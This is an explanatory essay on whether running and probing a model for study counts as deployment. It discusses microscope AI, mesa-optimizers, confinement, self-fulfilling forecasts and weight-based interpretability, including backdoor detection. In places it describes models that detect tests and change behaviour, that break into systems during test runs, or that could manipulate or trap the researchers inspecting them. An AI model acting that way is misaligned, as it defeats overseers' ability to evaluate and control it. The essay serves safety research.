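# Does running and probing an AI model for study already count as deploying it?

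## What it means to run a model and what it means to deploy one

Microscope AI is a proposal for extracting knowledge from a powerful AI model without using the model to perform tasks. Developers would train the model to predict a large body of data, and researchers would then examine its internals to find out what it had learned and use that knowledge elsewhere. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly every mental task). The worry is that examining a model's internals usually requires running it, and a running model may already influence the world in the ways microscope AI is meant to prevent.

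To judge that worry, we need to know what a computer does when it runs a model and what people mean when they say a company has deployed one. "Running" has a fairly exact meaning, but people use "deploying" in at least three senses and switch between them.

### One prompt, followed through a model

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Stored on a disk, the weights are a very long file that does nothing by itself.

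The textbook's example of a prompt is "so long and thanks for". Software splits this into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which the model's layers process in order. At each layer, the computer multiplies and adds using that layer's weights, producing new numbers called activations for the next layer. The activations are specific to this input and are lost when the computation ends unless someone saves them. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the computation from input to scores is called a forward pass. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^z, where z is a token's score, by the sum of e^z over all the tokens. In the textbook's simplified example, the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

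The model's computation ends there, with a table of probabilities and no text. To produce text, a second program uses a random number to pick a token according to those probabilities, so "all" has a 0.44 chance of being picked. If it picks "all", the program adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02, and the program picks again. This loop is called sampling, and someone has to write it and run it.

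Tool use also requires a further program, which scans the sampled text for commands and executes them. The result is an agent, which can send an email or change a file. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw the line between model and system here, after reviewing several hundred papers and more than eighty regulatory and technical documents. They write that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." They define a model as the trained numbers plus the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it. Activations are temporary results and belong to neither.

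The distinction between model and system shows where the power to act comes from, but it can't separate study from deployment, because both involve a system. Nobody ever runs a bare model. Even a researcher who types in a prompt and records the activations has supplied an interface for inputs and outputs, and so has built a very small system.

A researcher can stop before sampling any text and still learn things that the text would not show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Among the activations they found a group that represents Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether this group affected the answer, they suppressed it and switched on the corresponding California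 group, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then produced "Sacramento".

So the finding needed runs on two different prompts and a third run that the researchers altered partway through. It also needed the output. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect of such changes on the model's output as their most important source of validation, because the method that first suggests a mechanism works on an approximate copy of the model and can mislead. This is where the worry about microscopes arises in practice. Looking inside a model is in principle separate from looking at its output, but in this experiment the researchers could not study the inside well without also checking the output.

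### The same weights in a laboratory and in a product

At the time of that experiment Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a commercial product. A customer whose request reached the model as exactly the same tokens would have set off the same arithmetic as the researchers did. If w stands for the weights and x for the input, the scores are some fixed function f(w, x), and the function has no further slot for the fact that this is only an experiment. (Chips round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally tip a close choice between two tokens. Sampling adds a random draw, but with the same draw the text is the same too.)

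Any difference between studying a model and deploying it must therefore lie in the inputs, in what the output is connected to, or in how someone uses the result. A product usually adds standing instructions, earlier conversation and retrieved documents to the customer's words, while a researcher may prefer one clean sentence. Researchers who edit activations, as in the California swap, in effect add another input halfway through the computation. A product may send its output to a screen, a database or a payment service, whereas the researcher saves it to a results file. The customer wants the answer for some purpose, but the researcher may have no interest in Austin.

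An input that leads a model to work out a way into a computer network will do so on a researcher's machine as well as in a deployed product, so safety in the laboratory depends entirely on what the machine connects to and who reads the result. A model can still behave differently under study, but only if something in its input differs. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a large scientific review, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. The cue might be a task that looks too neat or the name of a company that doesn't exist. Researchers who use artificial inputs may therefore be studying a computation that customers would never trigger.

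### Three things that people call deployment

In much writing on risk, deploying a model means releasing it to people outside the organisation that built it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term this way and treats the deployment decision as a choice of whether and how to release a product.

Others use "deployment" to mean that somebody relies on the model's outputs for a purpose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) discusses models used inside the company that made them. It describes such a model as functioning, performing tasks and generating value, and contrasts this with development, when the tool is not yet operational.

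The remaining sense is exposing the world to the model's influence through any channel. A channel of influence is any route by which the computation can change something outside the model, including what a reader believes. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term "actuators" for things that translate a system's output into an effect, such as code repositories, robots, and people who take directions from a model. On that view, a person at a screen connects the model to the world just as a robot does.

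These senses come apart in practice:

- Reliance without release. Meta used a system called TestGen-LLM on the Instagram and Facebook platforms and, as Stix and colleagues report, kept it entirely in-house. OpenAI likewise had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it.
- Release without reliance. Suppose a university group posts the weights of a small model so that others can check the measurements in a paper. Anyone may download it, and nobody wants its text for anything.
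- Exposure without release or reliance. In 2026 unreleased models broke into other companies' systems during test runs. No outsider had access to the models, and the developers wanted the outputs only as test results.

Microscope AI clearly avoids release. Its supporters' case also requires it to avoid exposure, or at least greatly narrow it, which is much harder to show.

Whether a model counts as "internally deployed" depends on the definition used. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Read literally, this includes a model that only one interpretability team may open and probe. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this definition because it leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company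 and are also on sale. They use "unreleased" for models that outsiders cannot get, and call a model internally deployed when it carries out "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues include model evaluations and safety research in their list of privileged tasks, but they count a model as deployed only if it performs the task itself. A model that grades another model's answers is therefore deployed, while the model it grades is so far only a test subject. Probing an unreleased model counts as internal deployment under Stix and colleagues' definition but not under this narrower one. The narrower definition suits its purpose, which is to decide what companies should disclose about the work they give their models. It would be a poor guide to exposure, because a model under test can reach the outside world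 without doing any work for its developer.

### Five questions to put to every case

Since the word settles so little, it is more useful to ask the same plain questions about each way of studying a model.

1. Who chooses the input? A researcher who writes every prompt in advance knows what the model will receive. Once the input includes web pages, other people's messages or the replies of a tool, the researcher has lost part of that control, and the model may compute things that nobody planned to examine.

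2. What leaves the machine: a number, a picture, text or an action? The amount matters as well as the kind. A yes-or-no reading from a probe, a small classifier that someone has trained to detect one property in the activations, carries at most one bit of information. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a reply of 300 tokens has room for some 4,700. But looking inside is not narrow in itself. A model with 32 layers that each pass on 4,096 numbers per token produces 131,072 activations for every token it reads. The narrowness comes from how severely the researchers summarise these before anyone looks.

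3. Who or what receives it? A file that nobody opens is about as inert as a recipient can be. A program that executes whatever arrives is at the other extreme. People fall in between: they can doubt what they read and check it, and they can also be wrong, hurried or persuaded.

4. Does anyone rely on the result for anything beyond learning about the model? Here microscope AI is in an odd position, because reliance is the whole point of it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how neural networks compute what they compute, ask what people might learn about protein folding from a model that predicts protein structure. Anyone who designs a drug on the strength of the answer is relying on the model, even if it never produced a sentence. A microscope that works will get a "yes" to this question, so its safety has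 to come from the answers to the others.

5. Do the results return to the model, through later inputs or through training? Sampling already contains a small loop of this kind, since each chosen token becomes part of the next input. A researcher who reads one result and writes the next prompt in response closes a larger and slower loop. Training closes the tightest, because it changes the weights themselves. Hubinger's post quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors about using what an interpretability tool displays as a training signal: the process then rewards a model for looking right in the tool, and it may end with a model that looks right and isn't.

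## The microscope proposal and the dispute over what makes it safe

Olah started from the idea that looking inside a neural network teaches people about more than the network. In an essay that Hubinger quotes in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah compares a network to a telescope, whose users learn a little about the instrument and a great deal about the stars. A network that predicts text well must have picked up regularities in that text, so anyone who works out what it has learned also learns something about language, or about whatever the text describes.

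Microscope AI applies this idea to very capable models. Olah likes to explain it using Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence and takes the translation is using an oracle, a system valued for its answers. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate contains. A linguist might use it to study how two languages divide up the same meanings, without asking for a translation.

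Hubinger's post allows the insights to guide action not only through people but also "in some automated way". This is a large concession, because if a program reads a model's internals and acts on them with no person in between, the internals serve the same function as an agent's output text, and little difference remains between a microscope and an agent.

Olah did not expect microscopes to beat agents commercially. He was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for faults before release, though he thought a coalition with a long lead over its rivals might manage with microscopes for quite some time. Go provided an early test. Daniel Filan, reviewing the proposal a year or so later in the comments under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, noted that players had learned a lot by using go programs as oracles and studying the moves and winning chances they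 gave, but he knew of no new go knowledge that anyone had got from the programs' internals.

### Checking that the model does not search

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the proposal, which has two steps. First, developers train the predictive model and, as a safety check during training, use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimization. Then people study what it has learned. Hubinger thinks the approach would work best for a small number of important decisions, such as those a chief executive makes. It would not help with fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that putting a person in charge of each would be impractical.

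"Optimization" here means search: the model compares possible answers or plans against some objective and picks the one that scores best. Hubinger gives an example in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. Two models can both learn to solve mazes. One has picked up rules of thumb about when to go left or right, while the other takes in the whole maze, searches through the possible paths and chooses the best. Hubinger and his co-authors call the searching model a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta": training is itself a search, and the model's own search sits one level below it.)

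Training tests only a model's behaviour, so it can miss a wrong objective. Suppose every training maze has a green door at its exit. A model that searches for green doors will do just as well as one that searches for exits, and nobody will notice the difference until a green door appears somewhere other than the exit. Microscope AI is meant to avoid this problem by having no mesa-optimizer whose objective would need checking.

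A mesa-optimizer searches only while a computer is running it, either within one forward pass or over many if the model writes out its reasoning and reads it back. Step one is to check whether a capable model contains a dangerous search. Unless researchers can do that from the weights alone, they have to run the search in order to find it.

Each training step already runs the model on some data before adjusting the weights, so a model trained on trillions of tokens has done an enormous amount of computation before anyone uses the finished microscope. If running a capable predictor were too dangerous in itself, the objection would apply to building the microscope as much as to using it. Defenders of the proposal therefore need to argue that running the model is safe under some conditions and say what those conditions are.

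Hubinger doubts that step one's condition, no optimization, makes sense. He writes that it is an open question whether modelling and optimizing can be told apart. A good model of the world should be able to identify the best action for an agent in a given situation, which probably requires some kind of optimization. One commenter on the 2020 proposal asked how a model that never searches could estimate the chance that Apple's engineers will overcome a certain technical challenge. Looking for a solution helps in judging whether the engineers will find one. Developers could try to rule out such questions, but that would exclude business, war, politics and much of engineering, the subjects on which people would most like to consult a powerful model.

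Even if the distinction holds in theory, in practice a model might begin to search, and become deceptive, before the tools can detect it. Researchers would then go on to step two believing they had a plain predictor.

The Apple example does suggest a better place to draw the line. To predict what the engineers will do, a model may look for solutions itself and use the result to set a probability. It is much more worrying for a model to search its own possible outputs for one that will have some effect on its reader. A detector for search in general would flag both.

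### What the commenters thought a microscope was

Steven Byrnes drew the line in about the same place in a 2019 comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He argued that the important safety feature of microscope AI is that the system doesn't model the downstream consequences of its outputs, which "automatically rules out manipulation and deceit". Oracles can have this feature if developers build the interface for reading the model separately and don't let training shape it, but agents can't, because a robot has to model what its motor settings will do in order to vacuum a floor. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia". His 2020 overview defines a myopic model as one that determines its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences.

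Byrnes's condition, taken literally, asks too much of a language model. Its training text includes interpretability papers and many stories about people reacting to what a machine has written, and a good predictor of that text has to represent such things. Elsewhere Byrnes allows a weaker version, in which the system may incidentally model the effects of its outputs as long as it does nothing with the information. This version is more realistic but harder to check. Researchers would have to show how the model uses the information, which might be more difficult than showing that the information is absent.

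A commenter called Gurkenglas distinguished a microscope from an oracle in another way. An oracle answers people's questions, whereas a microscope "is shown a situation" and builds an internal model of it, which people then extract by reading its innards. On this account, running the model is part of the design, since someone has to present the situation and a computer has to process it. Safety comes partly from incentives, because developers must somehow reward an oracle for useful answers, but "microscopes cannot help but understand". Olah wrote that this matched his own reasons.

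Gurkenglas also wanted people to tell the model almost nothing while reading a great deal out of it, so that it could not tailor an attack to human beings. In the extreme case, developers would train it on an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go, and study whatever designs it came up with. Byrnes answered that such a model might be safer but would be much less useful, since it would know nothing about, for instance, the causes of Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes added that it could probably still learn quite a bit about the world by observing its own algorithm.

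Another commenter, Ofer, didn't accept the point about incentives. Developers have to train a microscope somehow, and training it on text rewards it for predicting the next word well. In Ofer's view, a microscope is distinguished by how people use it after training: they look inside it for insights and don't use its output. Ofer concluded that developers should build microscopes with training procedures that are themselves safe, not that any model becomes safe when people treat it this way. Another participant, who was less concerned, suggested that a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success) needs to be an agent only during training, and that researchers can inspect it afterwards without connecting it to anything.

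### An agent with its tools removed

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to run a warehouse by ordering stock, emailing suppliers and negotiating prices. Engineers then disconnect it from the email and ordering systems, and researchers run it on old records to see what it has learned about customer demand. Is the model now a microscope?

Running and probing this model is deployment by Ofer's definition, and whether it is safe depends on how the training went. The more relaxed commenter would say that removing the model's tools removed the danger. It did remove one kind, because the model can no longer send an email or buy anything, but it left the weights unchanged. Training rewarded the model for working out how a supplier would respond to a message, and it will probably do that again when researchers show it an old negotiation, so it fails Byrnes's test.

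How much this matters depends on whose reactions the model is predicting. A plan for getting a discount from a supplier who will never receive the email does no harm, and may be what the researchers want to learn. The plan becomes a problem if the model also infers that its actual audience is researchers and its skill at predicting suppliers carries over to them. A model trained only to predict warehouse records might acquire the same skill, but its training would not have rewarded it for influencing people.

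Gurkenglas wouldn't mind that the model began as an agent. Almost any goal gives a system some use for an accurate picture of the world, so even a badly aligned model would contain one worth studying. Gurkenglas would object to the inputs, since a model that has handled years of correspondence has seen a lot of human behaviour. Hubinger would reject the model at his first step simply because it plans.

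The verdicts differ because each condition protects against a different risk. Ofer's definition tests whether people are relying on the model's outputs. Cutting the model's connections stops it from acting. Only Byrnes and Gurkenglas address what happens to the person inspecting the model, so their conditions are the relevant ones for deciding whether study amounts to exposure. Those conditions also give some support to Olah's view that agents trained by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained to predict.

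### Whether looking can be dangerous

Ofer argued later in the discussion that a computer training a very large model might be dangerous even with no connection to anything, because researchers who look at the learned parameters might be manipulated. Ofer also suggested that an offline model could be worse than an agent with actuators. People may notice an agent's faults while it is still small and not very capable, but an offline model offers fewer such warnings.

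Byrnes had half-jokingly proposed guarding against this by burying the computer in a bunker and training the model under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them. After training, developers would cut the power, dig up the machine and inspect what the model had learned. Byrnes conceded that even this might fail, because an ambitious misaligned system could leave manipulative traps on the hard drive for whoever examined it.

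The philosopher David Chalmers had made a more general argument in 2010. He considered whether people could confine an advanced AI to a simulated world from which nothing leaks out, and concluded that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that is useful or interesting to us must have some effect on us. At a minimum we have to observe it, and observing it leaks information from its world into ours. Even if no one talked to it, a vastly superhuman AI with access to human texts could model much of our psychology and then behave in a way that would lead anyone watching to let it out.

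Chalmers inferred that a seal has to work in both directions, so designers must also keep information about humans from reaching the AI. Gurkenglas likewise advised telling the microscope almost nothing. Training a microscope on internet data breaks this rule before anyone opens it, but we can't learn much about our own world from a microscope built within the rule. Chalmers still thought confinement was worth attempting with early systems, since it is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

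The usual reply is that observation by itself only passes on information. To manipulate a reader, the model would need to represent that someone will read its activations and have some idea how, work out which activations would influence that reader in a particular way, and have some reason to produce them. Training on prediction doesn't obviously supply that reason. It compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so it doesn't reward a pattern that would fool a researcher next year but doesn't improve the current prediction.

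Byrnes imagined a case like this, in which a model fills a gap in a text with a plea for help from inside a computer chip, because it has worked out that the plea will get it easier text to predict afterwards. Another commenter replied that the plea is a bad prediction when the model makes it, so training discourages it whatever happens later. Byrnes agreed that training wouldn't reward the plea itself, but said it does reward a general habit of using any pattern that helps predict what comes next. In a capable enough model, those patterns might include the model's own effect on its future inputs.

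The reply seems good enough for an ordinary predictor. Chalmers's scenario requires a system that would choose to get out, and a leak of information is harmless if nothing has selected the information for its effect on us. The reply is less reassuring for the warehouse model, or for any system that has aims and a detailed picture of its readers. The first requirement is also easier to meet than it was in 2019, because some models can now detect when people are testing them. Gurkenglas suggested a partial defence: have the program that interprets the model examine it from a randomly chosen perspective, so that a trap that depends on how the researcher examines the model would usually fail.

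### Forecasts that change what they predict

The reply leaves out a way of influencing people that involves no anticipation at all. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a small bank will run out of cash this month. If nobody hears the forecast, the chance is 0.1. If newspapers publish a forecast of p, nervous depositors take their money out and the chance becomes

0.1 + 0.8p.

A forecast of 0.1 is exactly right if nobody reads it. Once the newspapers print it, the chance of failure rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the forecast is too low.

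Suppose the developers then retrain the model on what happens after publication, over a large number of similar banks. 18 per cent of them fail, so the model's forecast rises to 0.18. Publishing that forecast raises the failure rate to 0.244, and publishing the next raises it to about 0.295. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5. The process settles at 0.5 because publishing a forecast of 0.5 produces a failure rate of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecasts are then accurate, but five times as many banks fail as would have failed if the newspapers had printed nothing.

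The model never needed to represent a newspaper, a depositor or itself. The essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes the same drift in an imaginary forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic. People keep trying to correct its errors until it happens upon a fixed point, a forecast that comes true when people hear it. A smarter machine might foresee this process and announce the fixed point immediately.

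A forecaster that chose its forecasts for their consequences would behave differently. Suppose its penalty is the squared error: (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. With the chance of failure at 0.1 + 0.8p, the expected penalty comes to

0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

At p = 0.5 the penalty is 0.25, the worst possible. The forecaster can get the lowest penalty, 0.1, by publishing either 0 or 1. Both forecasts are slightly dishonest, since publishing 0 makes the true chance of failure 0.1 and publishing 1 makes it 0.9, so that nine banks in ten fail. But both make the outcome easier to predict.

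Byrnes's condition would exclude the second forecaster, which selects its output based on the output's predicted effects, but not the first, which does a lot of damage even though it models only banks. So a model can satisfy the condition and still have a large influence on the world if people act on its output and the results feed back into it.

Many kinds of study don't complete that loop. If researchers read a forecast out of a fixed model and keep it in the laboratory, depositors never hear of it. If the researchers publish it but leave the model unchanged, the forecast is wrong once, by 0.08, and doesn't drift. Depositors respond to the number whether it came from a sentence the model wrote or from a probe on its activations, so microscope AI has no advantage over an oracle on this point.

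Retraining on later events completes the feedback loop. Training a successor on news reports that include the published forecast and its aftermath can also complete it, although that may take years and nobody may think of it as feedback. A laboratory could also complete the loop by selection alone. If it publishes forecasts from several fixed models, each for a different group of banks, and keeps the model with the lowest average penalty, it will tend to keep one that outputs 0 or 1, even if none of the models was optimizing for that.

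Questioning a model in several rounds can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In one of Byrnes's examples, researchers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then train it further on journal articles about that material, so its answer determines what it is trained on next. Byrnes also pointed out that this can happen by accident, for instance when someone inspects a model's internal logs and restarts it with different inputs because of what they found.

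The risk depends on the subject being studied as much as on the method. A protein folds the same way whatever anyone publishes about it, so the 0.8 in the formula becomes 0 and there is no fixed point to drift towards. Researchers who use a microscope to study chemistry can therefore publish and retrain without this particular worry. If they studied banks, elections or epidemics, they would have to keep the consequences of their own publications out of the training data, and even then their first published forecast about a bank could start a run on it.

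## Reading a model's weights without running it

In the most cautious version of microscope AI, researchers would analyze the trained model's weights mathematically without ever running it on an input. A model that isn't running can't search for a plan, guess who is watching or write a sentence, so this would close most of the routes of influence discussed so far. But it is only worth doing if researchers can learn enough from the weights alone.

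### A two-by-two matrix

Take a layer with two inputs, a and b, and two outputs. Its weights form a matrix with −1 and 1 in the first row and 1 and −1 in the second, so the outputs are

−1 × a + 1 × b = b − a

1 × a − 1 × b = a − b.

We don't need to run this layer to know what it does. It takes differences, and the formulas hold for every pair of inputs.

Networks usually follow such a matrix with a nonlinearity, an operation that no matrix can reproduce. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the outputs become max(0, b − a) and max(0, a − b). Inputs of 3 and 5 give 2 and 0, while 5 and 3 give 0 and 2. We can still write down the rule, but which output is zero depends on the inputs, and each output's average depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose a and b are either independent draws from a standard bell curve or always equal. Before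 the ReLU, the first output averages 0 in both cases. After it, the average is 1/√π, or about 0.56, in the first case and 0 in the second.

This layer has only two cases, a larger than b and b larger than a. Further layers split the cases again, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with depth. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how soon this makes networks hard to explain. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. One family of networks in the collection is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two, the researchers built a perfect network by hand around the matrix above. From the trained version's 10 weights, they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the rate they measured. They more or less understand a version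 with 32 weights, but they could explain only part of the next one they studied closely, which has 432.

### What an attention head looks for and copies

Some parts of a language model are easier to read because they contain no ReLU. Most language models today are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between tokens. As the model processes a token, each head scores that token and all the earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

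Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with a single layer of heads and no other layers. In such a model, researchers can multiply a head's matrices together in advance and get two tables:

- The attention table is W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E. Here W_E turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the head's "query" and "key" matrices, W_Q and W_K, compare two such lists. Each entry gives the score that one token assigns to another.
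- The copying table is W_U W_O W_V W_E. The head's "value" and "output" matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies, and W_U turns the result into scores for the next token. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another.

Suppose the attention table shows that "in" and "at" both attend to an earlier "keep", and the copying table shows that attending to "keep" makes "mind" and "bay" more likely to come next. The head then helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the copying table does not depend on the current token, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such mistakes just by looking at the tables.

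Elhage and colleagues also found facts about the world in the weights, a very small-scale example of microscope AI. One pattern makes "nes" more likely after "K" when "Israel" has appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. They suggest that someone who had never heard of the Knesset could learn of it this way, perhaps using a search engine to make sense of the fragments.

Building the tables takes no forward pass, but it resembles part of one. The "keep" column of the copying table contains exactly what the head would add to the model's scores if it attended only to "keep". Multiplying out the matrices is therefore like running one short path through the model on every token in the vocabulary. But researchers don't feed in any text or combine the paths into an output from the model.

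With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people need summaries. One summary uses eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. A positive stretching factor (eigenvalue) in the copying table means that a group of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

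The method works less well as models grow. The heads in a second layer read the first layer's output, which depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues also left out the MLP layers, which contain nonlinearities and alternate with attention layers in ordinary transformers. They called this a major weakness of their work.

### Layers that are easier to read

Developers could use a different nonlinearity. Suppose the layer in the small example squares b − a instead of cutting off negative values. The output is then (b − a)² for every input. The matrix that describes it has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, so the output depends on the difference between the inputs and not on their sum.

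Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did this with whole layers. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and each output then equals

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where x is the input and the v's and λ's are eigenvectors and eigenvalues calculated from the weights. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for "5" picked out the stroke across the top. Another network had to say whether an image resembled a particular "1" or its negative. One eigenvector revealed the hidden rule, whereas earlier researchers, working on a conventional network, had needed the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues even used the weights to design patterns that make a network misread digits, without a single forward pass.

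Their work on language models still used forward passes. To find out what a layer deep in the model contributes, they needed meaningful output directions, which they took from dictionaries of features learned from activations. Using these directions, they found a small circuit that turns "not" plus a negative word into a prediction of positive words. They argue that bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly, but the method doesn't work on a model already trained with other layers.

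A later approach forces most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated test of whether each of the tens of thousands of remaining weights has a simple explanation. The test compares each explanation with the weight's effects, so it probably requires running the model.

### Proofs instead of test runs

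In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much they could prove about a transformer from its weights. They trained 151 small models, each with one attention head, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. The models got 99.92 per cent right on average. Proving a model's accuracy by running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

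The weights show how the models do it. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 7, 12, 40 and 41, it puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so 41 should get the highest score.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues assume that whatever it leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. One proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If a model is right on the relevant inputs containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on an input that mixes them. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy on average. A shorter proof treats parts of the model separately and assumes the worst about each. It takes about 2²¹ operations but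 guarantees only 70.2 per cent. The lower figure reflects what this proof fails to establish, not a drop in the models' accuracy.

The 95 per cent proof still, in effect, evaluates the model, but on far fewer inputs. The shorter proof uses worst cases that are assembled from the matrices and needn't match any real input. But even here, the researchers first ran the models to check the explanation, for instance by switching off one component and measuring the accuracy.

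Small errors are the main obstacle to larger proofs. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means. That seems a more realistic use than certifying a large model.

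### Estimates without samples

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might settle for describing what typically happens instead of the worst case. ARC, which funded their project, has taken this route. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over random inputs. They describe the inputs by their means, variances, correlations and finer statistics called cumulants, and calculate how each layer changes these, instead of using the usual method of running many inputs and averaging the outputs. The figure of 0.56 for the small matrix comes from a similar calculation, which uses the spread of b − a and doesn't try any pairs of numbers.

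For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did particularly well on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a calculation using about as much compute as N runs sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. Events that rare would probably not occur even once in N runs.

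Studying a model's weights without running it matters for safety because a capable model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. AIcrowd, which ran a public contest with ARC on estimating networks from their weights, gives this as a reason not to rely on running a model on many inputs. A calculation on the weights doesn't run the model, so there is no test for it to recognise. The contest's second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

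So far, though, Wu and colleagues' method works on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for researchers to find. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder, because training creates patterns that the current statistics don't capture.

The boundary between such an estimate and a run is also not sharp, because researchers can make the range of inputs as narrow as they like. If they shrink it to a single input, the variances vanish and the calculation becomes an ordinary forward pass. An average over millions of possible prompts is a statistic about the model, but a good estimate of its reply to one particular question is effectively the same as running the model on that question.

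### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can learn more about large models from their weights if they look only at what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model, called the base model, further, usually on a narrower set of data. It can insert a backdoor, so that a secret phrase switches off the model's safety training. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into simple parts. Each part detects one pattern in a layer's input and adds one direction to the layer's output. The strongest parts often correspond to new behaviour.

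Finding these directions requires only the two sets of weights. To detect a backdoor in use, however, Zhong and Raghunathan learn the normal range from ordinary chats, then run the model and compare its activations with the directions. They report catching 93 to 100 per cent of triggered responses with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a wider range for the same method, 56 to 100 per cent, and notes that the method explains the directions by grouping transcripts.

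Two later papers rely more on the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tries to recover the trigger itself by comparing the suspect model with harmless fine-tunes of the same base. This doesn't require running the suspect model, though someone must have trained the harmless ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates eight directions per layer into vocabulary tokens. The translation needs no forward pass if it uses only the model's own output matrix, but a translator fitted to sample text would need one.

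The method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) requires running the model, though the title may suggest that it only reads weights. It adds a small set of trained weights that make a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words, which people then read.

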